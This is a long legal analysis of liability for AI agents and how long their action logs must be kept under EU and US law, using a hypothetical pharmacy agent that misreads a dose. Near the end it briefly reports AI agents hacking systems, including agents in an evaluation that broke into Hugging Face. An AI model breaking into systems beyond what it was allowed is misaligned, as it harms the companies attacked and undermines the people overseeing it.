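Germany's Road Traffic Act has a better rule for cars with automated driving functions. The car must record the time and its position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. The normal storage period is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The car's keeper must then have the data sent to anyone who needs them for a legal claim over that accident.

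This model works for cars because everyone involved notices a crash. It would be attractive for AI agents too, since it keeps most logs only briefly and saves the ones that matter, but their mistakes can go unnoticed. A patient who takes the wrong dose may feel nothing for months, so nobody would know which log to save.

| Duty | Record | Minimum period | Holder | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
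| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic log of events | System must be able to log for its lifetime | Provider builds it in | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation, including test reports | 10 years from market launch | Provider | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs under the provider's control | 6 months | Provider | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Logs under the deployer's control | 6 months | Deployer | 2 Dec 2027 or 2 Aug 2028 |
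| AI Act, Article 53 | Model documentation | None stated; 10 years under the Code | Developer of a general-purpose model | 2 Aug 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted originals of published documents | 5 years | Frontier developer | 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unredacted originals of published documents | 5 years | Frontier developer | 1 Jan 2027 |
| California employment regulations | Automated-decision data | 4 years | Employer | 1 Oct 2025 |
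| German Road Traffic Act | Changes of control, takeover requests and faults | 6 months; 3 years after an accident | Keeper of the car must arrange access | 2017 |

### What the duties leave out

The pharmacy's agent probably isn't high-risk. Annex III includes software that sorts emergency patients, but not software that processes repeat prescriptions. An agent that recommended doses might count as a medical device and so come under Annex I, but this one is only supposed to copy them. The Omnibus added that a system whose failure would endanger health counts as a safety component even if its job is automation or convenience. That addition matters only if the agent is part of a product that needs outside approval under the Annex I laws, even though it seems to fit the patient's case. Agents that book travel, answer customers or write software are even less likely to count as high-risk.

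A customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by using an ordinary agent for a new, high-risk purpose. The original developer normally has to help by supplying technical documentation, but under the Omnibus it can avoid this duty if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the customer responsible for logging even if it doesn't control the logs.

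The rules above also require developers to keep documents about a model but not its weights, so the pharmacy's developer could delete the old version the day after replacing it. The AI Act comes closest to protecting the weights in its rules on serious incidents with high-risk systems. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the causes. That rule doesn't help if the developer retires and deletes the model before anyone reports an injury.

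Unreleased models are mostly outside the European duties too, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased model can still injure people outside the company if it runs as an agent with internet access. American law requires slightly more. According to Davis Polk, New York requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California has a similar requirement, but a summary of a risk assessment would not show what an agent did at a particular time.

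### A claim that arrives after the log has gone

The last gap would remain even if the pharmacy's agent were high-risk and its developer obeyed every rule. Under the EU's new product liability directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knows, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. She must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

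Suppose the developer launches the agent after the postponed duties have begun, and the wrong dose slowly damages the patient's kidneys.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2028 | The developer puts the agent on the EU market |
| 6 November 2028 | The agent reads 5 mg and orders 50 mg |
| 6 May 2029 | The six-month minimum ends, and the developer and the pharmacy delete their logs |
| 10 September 2029 | A specialist connects the kidney damage with the tablets |
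| 10 December 2029 | The patient learns that the agent placed the order and who made it |
| 10 December 2032 | Her three years to sue run out |
| 1 September 2038 | The developer may discard its technical documentation |

By the time she suspects the agent, the log has been gone for seven months, and she still has three years to sue. The test reports are kept until 2038, but they can't replace the log. If the agent had not been high-risk, the developer would have deleted the log on 6 December 2028 under its 30-day schedule.

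She would normally have two years to sue over a personal injury in California and three in New York, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required the developer to keep her log.

She could argue that six months is only a minimum, and that the "appropriate" period for an agent handling medicines must allow for injuries that take longer to appear. That's reasonable, but the developer could reply that the purposes listed in Article 12 don't include compensating patients. If the court agreed with the developer, the deletion would have been lawful, and the reasoning in *Johnstone* would rule out a presumption.

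## How far does European law already presume facts against a party without records?

In 2019, experts advising the European Commission proposed a presumption that, at least as worded, would help the patient even if the developer had deleted her log on schedule. The European Union has since adopted a narrower rule. It applies when a developer withholds evidence or never built a log the law required, but probably not when a developer deleted a log before anybody asked for it.

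### Logging by design

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made the proposal in findings 20 to 23 of its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. Producers would have a duty to build in a way to record how their technology operates, which the group called "logging by design". The duty would apply only where people typically need such records to find out whether a risk of the technology has materialised. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, other ways of getting the information and the effect on other people's rights. The group thought self-driving cars would pass this test and a talking doll would not.

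If the logged information is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, the court would presume any element of liability the information would have been used to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

The group gives the example of a collision between two self-driving cars that injures B, the owner of one of them. The cars would normally exchange signals to settle which enters the lane first. B sues A, the owner of the other car, who refuses to disclose its data. The court therefore presumes that A's car signaled B's to go first and then went first itself. In a variation, A's car never recorded this data. If A has to pay B for that reason alone, A can recover the money from the car's producer under finding 23.

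This presumption stays close to what the missing record would have shown. In the pharmacy case, the court would presume that the agent changed the dose, but not that the developer was careless.

However, the findings set no period for keeping logs. Finding 22 covers any "absence of logged information", but its explanation refers to breach of a duty to log and disclose. The pharmacy's developer could argue that it had logged every order, as required, and no longer had the logs to disclose. Unlike Florida's rule for hospitals, the finding also doesn't depend on whether the victim has other evidence. B's own car, for example, may have recorded the signal it received, in which case B hardly needs a presumption.

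Finding 23 addresses a problem the Florida Supreme Court saw in *Valcin*, where it said that penalising one party for a missing record can be unfair if only another party could have made it. Under the finding, the pharmacy could compensate the patient and then pass the cost to the developer. But the finding covers only producers that failed to equip their technology with logging facilities. This developer equipped the agent with them and then deleted the log, so the pharmacy might be left to pay.

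Some legal scholars objected that the proposal would do too little for victims. A company could avoid the presumption by handing over its logs. The victim would then have to find the relevant entries and pay an engineer to interpret them, which could cost more than a small claim is worth. They also feared that victims who no longer had to prove a defect might still have to prove causation, and that countries would apply the group's vague conditions differently. They thought one set of rules could not suit everything from trading software to artificial limbs.

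The objection about cost is stronger for a delivery drone than for the pharmacy log, which anyone can read. The scholars preferred strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, for whoever controls and profits from a technology. Strict liability alone wouldn't solve the patient's main problem, which is showing that the agent changed the dose. The scholars suggested that the law might also presume defect and causation, and let the company contest them. That would help her whether or not the log was missing, and the developer would have a reason to keep logs to rebut the presumption.

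### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was more cautious. It would have applied to lawsuits based on fault and created no new duty to keep records. It relied on court orders and two rebuttable presumptions.

The orders applied only to high-risk AI systems. An injured person could ask the company for relevant evidence. If it refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, but she would need to present facts and evidence that made her claim plausible. Once she had sued, she could also ask the court to order the company to preserve evidence. If the company disobeyed an order in the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing her informal request would not trigger the presumption.

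The other presumption linked the developer's fault to what its AI system did. Suppose a patient proves that a developer fell short of a legal accuracy standard, and that she was injured because its AI system ordered the wrong dose. She may still be unable to prove that the poor accuracy led to that order. The court would have presumed the link if it was reasonably likely and the standard was directly intended to prevent that kind of injury.

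Missing records played almost no part in this second presumption. For providers of high-risk systems, the proposal listed the breaches that counted, such as poor training data, inadequate human oversight or poor cybersecurity. The list left out the AI Act's logging duty. The European Commission explained that failing to file required documents with an authority could not be considered likely to have influenced a system's output. This is correct, and it also applies to logs, since a missing log doesn't make an agent misread a prescription. The argument for presuming facts when records are missing is that nobody can find out what happened without them, and the proposal addressed that problem only when a company disobeyed a court.

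In a high-risk case, the court could not have presumed causation if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove it. A developer with good records could therefore have used them to keep the burden of proving causation on the claimant.

The directive would have given the pharmacy patient little help. Her agent is probably not high-risk, in which case the court could not have used these orders. Even if it were, only someone who had already sued could ask for a preservation order, so she would have had to notice her injury, trace it to the agent and file a lawsuit within 30 days. After that, the developer could have truthfully answered a disclosure order by saying that the log no longer existed. This would not have triggered the presumption, which covered only evidence "at its disposal". The presumption of causation could apply to ordinary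 AI systems where proof was excessively difficult, but she would first have had to establish that the developer was at fault.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it intended to drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. American opposition may have influenced the decision, but the proposal was already in trouble. In May, the European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and asked the lead committee to propose rejecting it, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

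IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU. In 2022 the Commission had argued that rules would fragment without it. Both arguments had some merit, because the proposal would have given every country the same minimum rules but let countries keep or adopt others that favoured claimants more.

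The official notice withdrawing the AI liability proposal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). In December the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

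### What the patient can demand

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has become law. Under Article 2, it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, although other provisions imply that it also covers products launched on that day. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An update that substantially modifies an AI system makes the system a new product, so an agent launched in 2025 could come under the new rules when its developer replaces the model.

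Software counts as a product however the developer supplies it, so the pharmacy's agent is a product even though it ran on remote servers. The patient still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

Article 9 helps her get evidence. After suing, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records, the order for 50 mg and her doctor's statement that he prescribed 5 mg would probably be enough. The court must then require the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This partly solves the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues described, because she can make her claim plausible without seeing the log.

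Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider the interests of both sides and of third parties. A developer may still have to disclose evidence that contains trade secrets, but the judge can restrict who sees a document, limit attendance at a hearing or allow access only to a redacted copy. The judge can also make the developer present its evidence in an easily understood form, if the cost is proportionate. According to recital 42, the developer may have to create a new document by compiling or sorting its evidence. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it.) The developer could therefore have to extract the patient's order from millions of log entries, which would reduce the expense that worried the expert group's critics.

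The developer can ask for evidence too. If it shows that it needs the claimant's medical history to answer the claim, the court must order her to disclose what is relevant, within the same limits.

The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If the developer rents its model from another company, and only that company has the log, the patient may have to rely on national rules to get the log. She could also sue the other company as the maker of a defective component.

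### What the court presumes

Article 10 of the directive contains five presumptions, three of which concern the defect. Under one of these, the court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9. This applies whatever the evidence was about, so a developer that withholds its test results faces the same presumption as one that withholds its log. The expert group's version was more precise, because the presumed fact depended on which information was missing.

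The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage she suffered. Recital 46 gives the example of a product that can't log its operation although EU or national law requires it to. This is the closest the directive comes to the missing-records presumption. The recital also helps the claimant answer an objection she faced under the AI Act, that lawmakers didn't write the logging rules to protect injured people, because it treats a missing logging function as a breach that triggers the presumption. The developer could still point to the article itself, which requires a connection between the safety rule and the damage.

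The third presumption of defect applies when an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle, much like the one in the German lemonade case. The pharmacy's agent may have malfunctioned just as obviously, but the patient needed the log to prove that it had.

The fourth presumption, that an established defect caused any damage typical of it, works well when somebody has identified the defect. If the court has presumed a defect only because the developer withheld evidence, nobody knows what was wrong with the agent, so it is hard to decide whether an overdose is typical of the defect.

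The last presumption is for claimants who, despite the defendant's disclosure, face excessive difficulties in proving their case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. She has to argue that the difficulties exist but doesn't have to prove them, and according to recital 48, she needn't explain how the AI system works.

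The defendant can rebut all five presumptions. The directive doesn't specify how strong the defendant's evidence must be, so it is unclear whether an engineer's testimony would be enough.

The developer bears the burden of proof on some issues from the start. For example, it can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer without evaluation records may struggle to prove this, which helps the patient even without a presumption.

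Records from another patient's case might also help her. Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Suppose a second pharmacy kept its own log, and a court used it to find that the same model version multiplied doses by ten. The first patient could argue that her agent had the same defect. An overdose is plainly typical of that defect, so the presumption of causation could complete her case. The developer might answer that the error was rare and that her doctor more likely caused the overdose, but it would have to support this without a log of her own case.

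### A log that no longer exists

On the most natural reading of the directive, a developer does not "fail to disclose" a log that it deleted months before the lawsuit. Article 9 covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a deleted log no longer is. According to Recital 46, the presumption is meant to encourage companies to comply with their obligation to disclose, and a company can't disclose a log it no longer has.

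The patient could reply that this reading rewards deletion, because a developer that would face a presumption for hiding a damaging log can avoid it by deleting all its logs every month. She could add that the directive tries to correct the manufacturer's advantage in access to information, and that deletion increases the advantage. These are good reasons to change the directive, but its present wording seems hard to interpret that way, at least for a log deleted before anyone complained. The argument would be much stronger if someone deleted the log after she had sued, because the evidence was at the developer's disposal when the case began. A log that survives on a backup tape is probably still at its disposal.

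If a log never existed, the patient needs the presumption about safety requirements, which depends on another law. The AI Act's logging requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and then only to high-risk systems. Even then, recital 46 gives the example of a product that lacks the "means to log". If a high-risk system recorded everything but its developer deleted the records after 30 days, in breach of the six-month minimum, the example wouldn't fit because the product had the means to log. The patient would have to argue that the rule on keeping logs is itself a product safety requirement.

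Each route therefore treats the same missing log differently.

| What happened to the log | Expert group's finding 22 | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Product Liability Directive, Article 10(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has it but disobeys a disclosure order | Agent presumed to have changed the dose | Breach of duty presumed, for high-risk systems only | Defect presumed |
| The developer deleted it after a court ordered it to keep the log | Same | Breach of duty presumed, for high-risk systems only | Defect probably presumed |
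| The schedule deleted it on day 30, before any complaint | Same on the finding's wording, though its explanation leaves room for doubt | No presumption | Probably no presumption |
| The system never made one, though the law required it | Same | No presumption | Defect presumed |
| The system never made one, and no law required it | Same, if logging would have been proportionate | No presumption | No presumption |

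The patient's own log is in the third row, so her best hope is the presumption for excessive difficulties. Complexity is only the main example of a difficulty in the wording, so a court could also consider the missing log, whoever was to blame for it. She still has to show that a defect is likely, but she can probably do so if the doctor testifies convincingly that he typed 5 mg and the pharmacy's edit history shows that nobody changed the figure.

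Suppose instead that the doctor doesn't remember and the edit history is incomplete. The judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the agent changed the dose, a 35% chance that the doctor mistyped it and a 25% chance that someone at the pharmacy altered the file. The agent is the most likely of the three, but few people would call it the likely cause. The directive gives no percentage, and Recital 48 explains only that the usual national standard, which often requires a high degree of probability, would be too demanding. The patient would probably lose at 40%, but under the expert group's rule she would win unless the developer could rebut the presumption. The presumption for excessive difficulties thus helps her least when the log was the only good evidence.

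National law can fill only part of this gap. Countries may not adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the directive on matters it covers, so a national law that presumed a defect whenever a log was missing would probably conflict with it. They can set their own penalties for disobeying a disclosure order, which recital 43 leaves to national law. Judges can also consider a suspicious deletion along with the other evidence. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies cites *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case under the old directive. The EU Court of Justice accepted a far-reaching French practice of presuming causation, but only because the practice did not fully reverse the burden of proof. By analogy, a judge might count deletion against the developer without treating it as enough by itself.

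The directive does not govern claims based on fault, so countries have more freedom there. If the patient sued for negligence, a German court could still apply the reasoning of the lemonade case to a developer that released an untested model.

*AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, advises companies to implement "robust documentation systems" now. That is sensible advice for a company that will have to rebut presumptions and prove its own defences. But a developer could follow it by keeping thorough test reports while still deleting its logs every month.

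### Who can claim, and for what

Only people can claim under the European Union's directive, so a business that loses its customer database cannot. An insurer that has paid an injured person can take over that person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use professionally. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs and recovering them costs money, the owner may have a claim.

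The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship at Davos. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves either, so it wouldn't help a job applicant whom hiring software rejected because of her age. People in these cases are the most likely to need a company's records, because they have no physical injury to show a court. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any victim and any damage for which national law allowed compensation.

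The directive covers the patient's injury, but the pharmacy couldn't use it to recover the cost of replacing tablets or the business it lost after the mistake. For those losses, it would have to rely on its contract with the developer or on other national law.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is responsible for the defects. An injured person can sue the company, but it may have no records of how volunteers built or tested the software.

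### Putting the directive into national law

EU countries must pass legislation to implement the directive, also by 9 December 2026, and send the Commission the text of their main new rules. If a country is late, the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to ask the judge to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, and that law may not contain a presumption that can be read that broadly.

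The wording on disclosure is the same for every country, so the EU's Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question of deleted logs after a national court refers it. That could take years. The directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The first official evaluation is due by December 2030.

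### The dispute in Parliament

Politicians are already arguing over whether the directive is enough. When the European Parliament debated global AI rules in Strasbourg on 22 October 2026, members also argued about the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. If a phone charger explodes, she said, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages".

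Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Omnibus, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that she accused the Socialists and Greens of living on a different planet while European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Virkkunen had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before, repeatedly describing the AI Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

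Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on different grounds. He told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments had shown "big reluctance". He also pointed out that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

The dispute doesn't strictly follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, had earlier joined the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei in asking the Commission to revive the directive, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. Benifei told Soares's publication that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

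Benifei's point is a good answer to Kokalari, since a fine wouldn't pay for the patient's treatment. The comparison with a phone charger is less persuasive, because the Product Liability Directive already treats software much as it treats chargers. Van Sparrentak has a stronger point about testing. A developer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, and the victim was a company, which can't claim under the directive anyway.

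A study that the European Parliament published in July 2025 went further than the 2022 proposal. It concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and called for strict liability, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*. Strict liability would spare claimants from proving fault, but it wouldn't settle what a court should do when the log is missing. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would settle that only where the company had disobeyed a court order. To help the pharmacy patient, lawmakers would have to add a rule closer to finding 22, with a definite period for keeping logs and a presumption that applies when a company deletes them too soon.

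## What have lawmakers and scholars proposed outside EU law?

The United States has no equivalent of finding 22, and few people have tried to draft one. Any draft would have to comply with the federal rules of evidence and the Constitution. Most American proposals on AI liability change what a claimant has to prove but do not address missing logs. The clearest exception is a clause in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

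### Rule 301

Because Rule 301 normally shifts only the burden of production, an engineer's testimony could be enough to defeat a presumption in the pharmacy case. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" approach.

Rule 301 constrains lawmakers less than it appears to. It does not apply where a federal statute provides otherwise, so Congress could write a presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion. Under Rule 302, state law decides the effect of a presumption on a claim that arises under state law, as most injury claims do. A state could therefore follow Florida's example and expect federal courts to apply its rule, except perhaps where Rule 37(e) already covers a lost electronic record. Rule 301 mainly restrains federal judges who want to create their own presumption for a federal claim, such as a job discrimination claim.

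### Trains, trucks and coal dust

The constitutional limit is harder to avoid. The government may not take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has long held that this requirement limits which facts a legislature can require courts to presume.

In *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910), the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law that presumed a railroad careless if its moving train had injured someone. The Court required "some rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed" and found one here. It also noted that the railroad could end the presumption just by producing some evidence of care.

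The Supreme Court struck down a similar Georgia law in *Western & Atlantic Railroad v. Henderson* (1929). The widow of a truck driver killed by a train at a crossing had sued the railroad. Georgia let the jury weigh the presumption against the railroad's evidence, whereas Mississippi's presumption disappeared once the railroad produced evidence. The Court objected that a collision at a crossing doesn't show whether the railroad, the driver, both or neither was careless.

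The Court was more generous in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), which concerned federal benefits for miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Over coal companies' objections, the Court upheld a presumption that a miner with the disease and at least ten years in the mines had developed it from that work. It even upheld an irrebuttable presumption that miners with the most severe form were totally disabled, treating it as a rule about who was entitled to benefits. The same year, the Court remarked in *Lavine v. Milne* that outside criminal law, the Constitution normally has little bearing on who carries the burden of persuasion.

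A state law that shifted the burden of persuasion on whether an AI system was defective, solely because a log was missing, would face a serious challenge under *Henderson*. Ten years underground makes coal dust a likely cause of a miner's lung disease. But careful and careless developers who delete logs after 30 days lose them at the same rate, so a missing log is no better evidence of a defect than the wrecked truck in *Henderson* was of the railroad's carelessness. A modern court might still uphold the law, given the 1976 decisions, but a careful drafter wouldn't rely on that.

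The simplest remedy is to require the claimant to prove more. Suppose the patient must first show that the dispensing system received an order for 50 mg, and her doctor testifies that he prescribed 5 mg. It is then rational to presume that the agent, which handled the dose in between, changed it. This presumption is also narrower, because it covers only what the log would have recorded. A legislature could instead make a log a required safety feature, so that a product without one is defective. Courts would then not have to presume anything about what happened on the day of the order, but the patient would still have to link the defect to her injury.

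Another old case supports presumptions against parties who withhold evidence. In *Hammond Packing Co. v. Arkansas* (1909), a meat company refused to provide witnesses and papers that the state demanded, and the state court entered a default judgment against it. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment, reasoning that refusing to produce material evidence amounted to admitting that the defence had no merit. This reasoning covers a developer that hides its log, but it fits badly if the developer deleted the log months earlier, unless the law had required the developer to keep it.

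A drafter could also justify the rule on grounds of fairness and policy, as the Florida Supreme Court did in *Valcin*, but the rule would then need the limits the court set there.

### The model bill with a records clause

The Future of Life Institute's bill would treat the most capable AI models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. It lists factors for courts to consider in deciding whether a model is defective, covering human control, safety and security measures, and testing before release. The developer would have to keep records on all of these, including logs of the model's behaviour, test results and incident reports, for at least six years after releasing the model. If the developer fails to produce the records for the relevant period, the court "may draw an adverse inference" on any factor those records concern.

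This clause doesn't require bad intent or even carelessness. It applies whether the developer deleted the records, never made them or refuses to hand them over, so the patient wouldn't have to work out which. The bill also creates the duty to keep the records, so the developer couldn't use its simplest defence, that it had no such duty.

It lets the court infer less, because the inference concerns only the factors for a defect. This works well for missing test results. If the developer can't produce any tests on dosage instructions, the court may infer that it ran none. But the patient needs the action log to prove that the agent changed her dose, and none of the factors covers that. Even if the court inferred from the missing log that the developer monitored its agent badly, she would still have to rule out that her doctor typed in the change. The court may also refuse to draw the inference,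 so she can't count on it when deciding whether to sue.

The retention period runs from the model's release, not from each action, so the developer can keep logs of later actions for less time. If it released the model on 1 September 2028, it would have to keep the log of an order from that November for almost six years, but could delete the log of an order from August 2034 after a month. This may rarely matter, because few models stay in service that long, but a legislature could easily fix it by counting from the action.

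A developer sued in federal court could argue that Rule 37(e) forbids the inference for electronic logs it lost by accident, but that argument would not cover logs it never made. There is also a gap in coverage when the company that built the pharmacy's agent rents its model from a larger developer. The duty to keep records then falls on the larger developer, which may never have had the agent's full log.

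Another part of the bill does shift the burden of proof, for a different reason. A developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. A developer that suspects the pharmacy's modifications caused the harm would want a copy of the original model to compare with the altered one, so it has a reason to keep old versions even without a penalty for deleting them.

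The records clause has received little publicity, even from its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a short summary from the institute for legislators, does not list the clause among the key provisions.

### Bills in Congress

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective. On 9 October, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, which does little for people whose injuries nobody has noticed. A policy of relying on lawsuits depends on injured people being able to prove what happened, and the main liability bills in Congress do little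 to help them prove it.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. It would let people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would cover financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so the man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship at Davos could sue under it, but not under the EU directive. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

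None of its provisions penalises missing records. The closest one applies to claims over careless design and lets a court infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of any specific defect. The incident must be of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and other causes must not have been solely responsible. This rule helps in cases such as a parked car bursting into flames. A wrong dose is a harder case because doctors and pharmacists also make such mistakes. In the earlier example where the judge saw a 40% chance that the agent had changed the dose, the patient would also lose under this rule. The log would have ruled out the other causes, so the inference is weakest when the log is missing.

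A second provision could matter if some other law required logs. A product that breaks a safety statute is "deemed defective" with respect to the risks that the statute was meant to reduce, and the developer can't rebut this. But the developer could reply that a log only helps explain a wrong dose and doesn't reduce the risk of one. The patient would also have to prove causation.

Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the pharmacy could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. It would then have to defend an agent it didn't build, without the developer's log or test results. Developers could have similar difficulty defending old conduct, because the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A March 2026 discussion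 draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains much the same liability claims.

Two bills from autumn 2026 followed a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October (Targeted News Service). It would amend the main federal law against computer hacking. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage.

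The published accounts of the bill's terms mention no consequence for missing records. Under the bill's test for developers, a report showing that the agent broke into test servers is excellent proof that the developer knew what the agent could do. If the developer never ran the test, the claimant must argue that it should have known. This weakens ignorance as a defence, but the developer is still better off than if it had a damaging report. The patient couldn't use the bill anyway, because her case involved no hacking.

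At a Senate hearing the day before, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research urged Congress to require developers to preserve agents' written reasoning, or "chain of thought". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also reported that the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers. The two recommendations would work well together, because strict liability doesn't produce evidence of what an agent did.

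Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) described it as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer would be responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. These accounts mention no rule on records. If that is all the draft does, the patient would no longer need to show that the developer was careless, but she would still have to show that its agent changed her dose.

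Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, building on a discussion draft from June, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft would have required companies that provide agents to keep real-time records that the user can review. Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice. This would create a duty to keep records without a presumption against companies that breach it, but a court that followed *Valcin* or *Byrnie* could build on that duty. The patient would again face the question of whom the duty protects, since the agent's user is arguably the pharmacy.

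### Presuming that opaque AI malfunctioned

Two American legal scholars have proposed a much broader presumption, which judges could adopt without legislation. When an advanced, opaque AI system makes a consequential decision about an individual, the court would presume that the system had malfunctioned, and the developer or vendor could rebut this by explaining the decision. The scholars apply the idea mainly to discrimination. If a hiring system rejects older applicants more often, the court would presume that it had malfunctioned and, on that basis, that it has an unlawful discriminatory effect.

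The proposal's presumption applies when a model is opaque, whether or not the developer kept records. It would cover a developer that kept every log if nobody could explain how its model reached a decision, but not one that used a simple, readable scoring formula and deleted its logs every night. Records still matter at the rebuttal stage, where good logs and test results give a developer more to work with. But logs mostly record what a model did, so they may not be enough for a court that wants to know why it made its decision.

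The proposal makes more sense for bias than for the pharmacy. A biased hiring model tends to repeat its bias across thousands of applicants, so its test results and overall statistics are relevant to each of them. A pharmacy agent that makes one error in 1,000 orders is equally opaque on all 1,000, so presuming a malfunction from opacity would be wrong nearly every time unless the patient first had to show that something had gone wrong with her order. *Henderson* is also a problem for such a presumption. If federal judges created the presumption for claims under federal discrimination law, the developer could remove it under Rule 301 by producing some contrary evidence.

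### Presuming that a developer used a protected work

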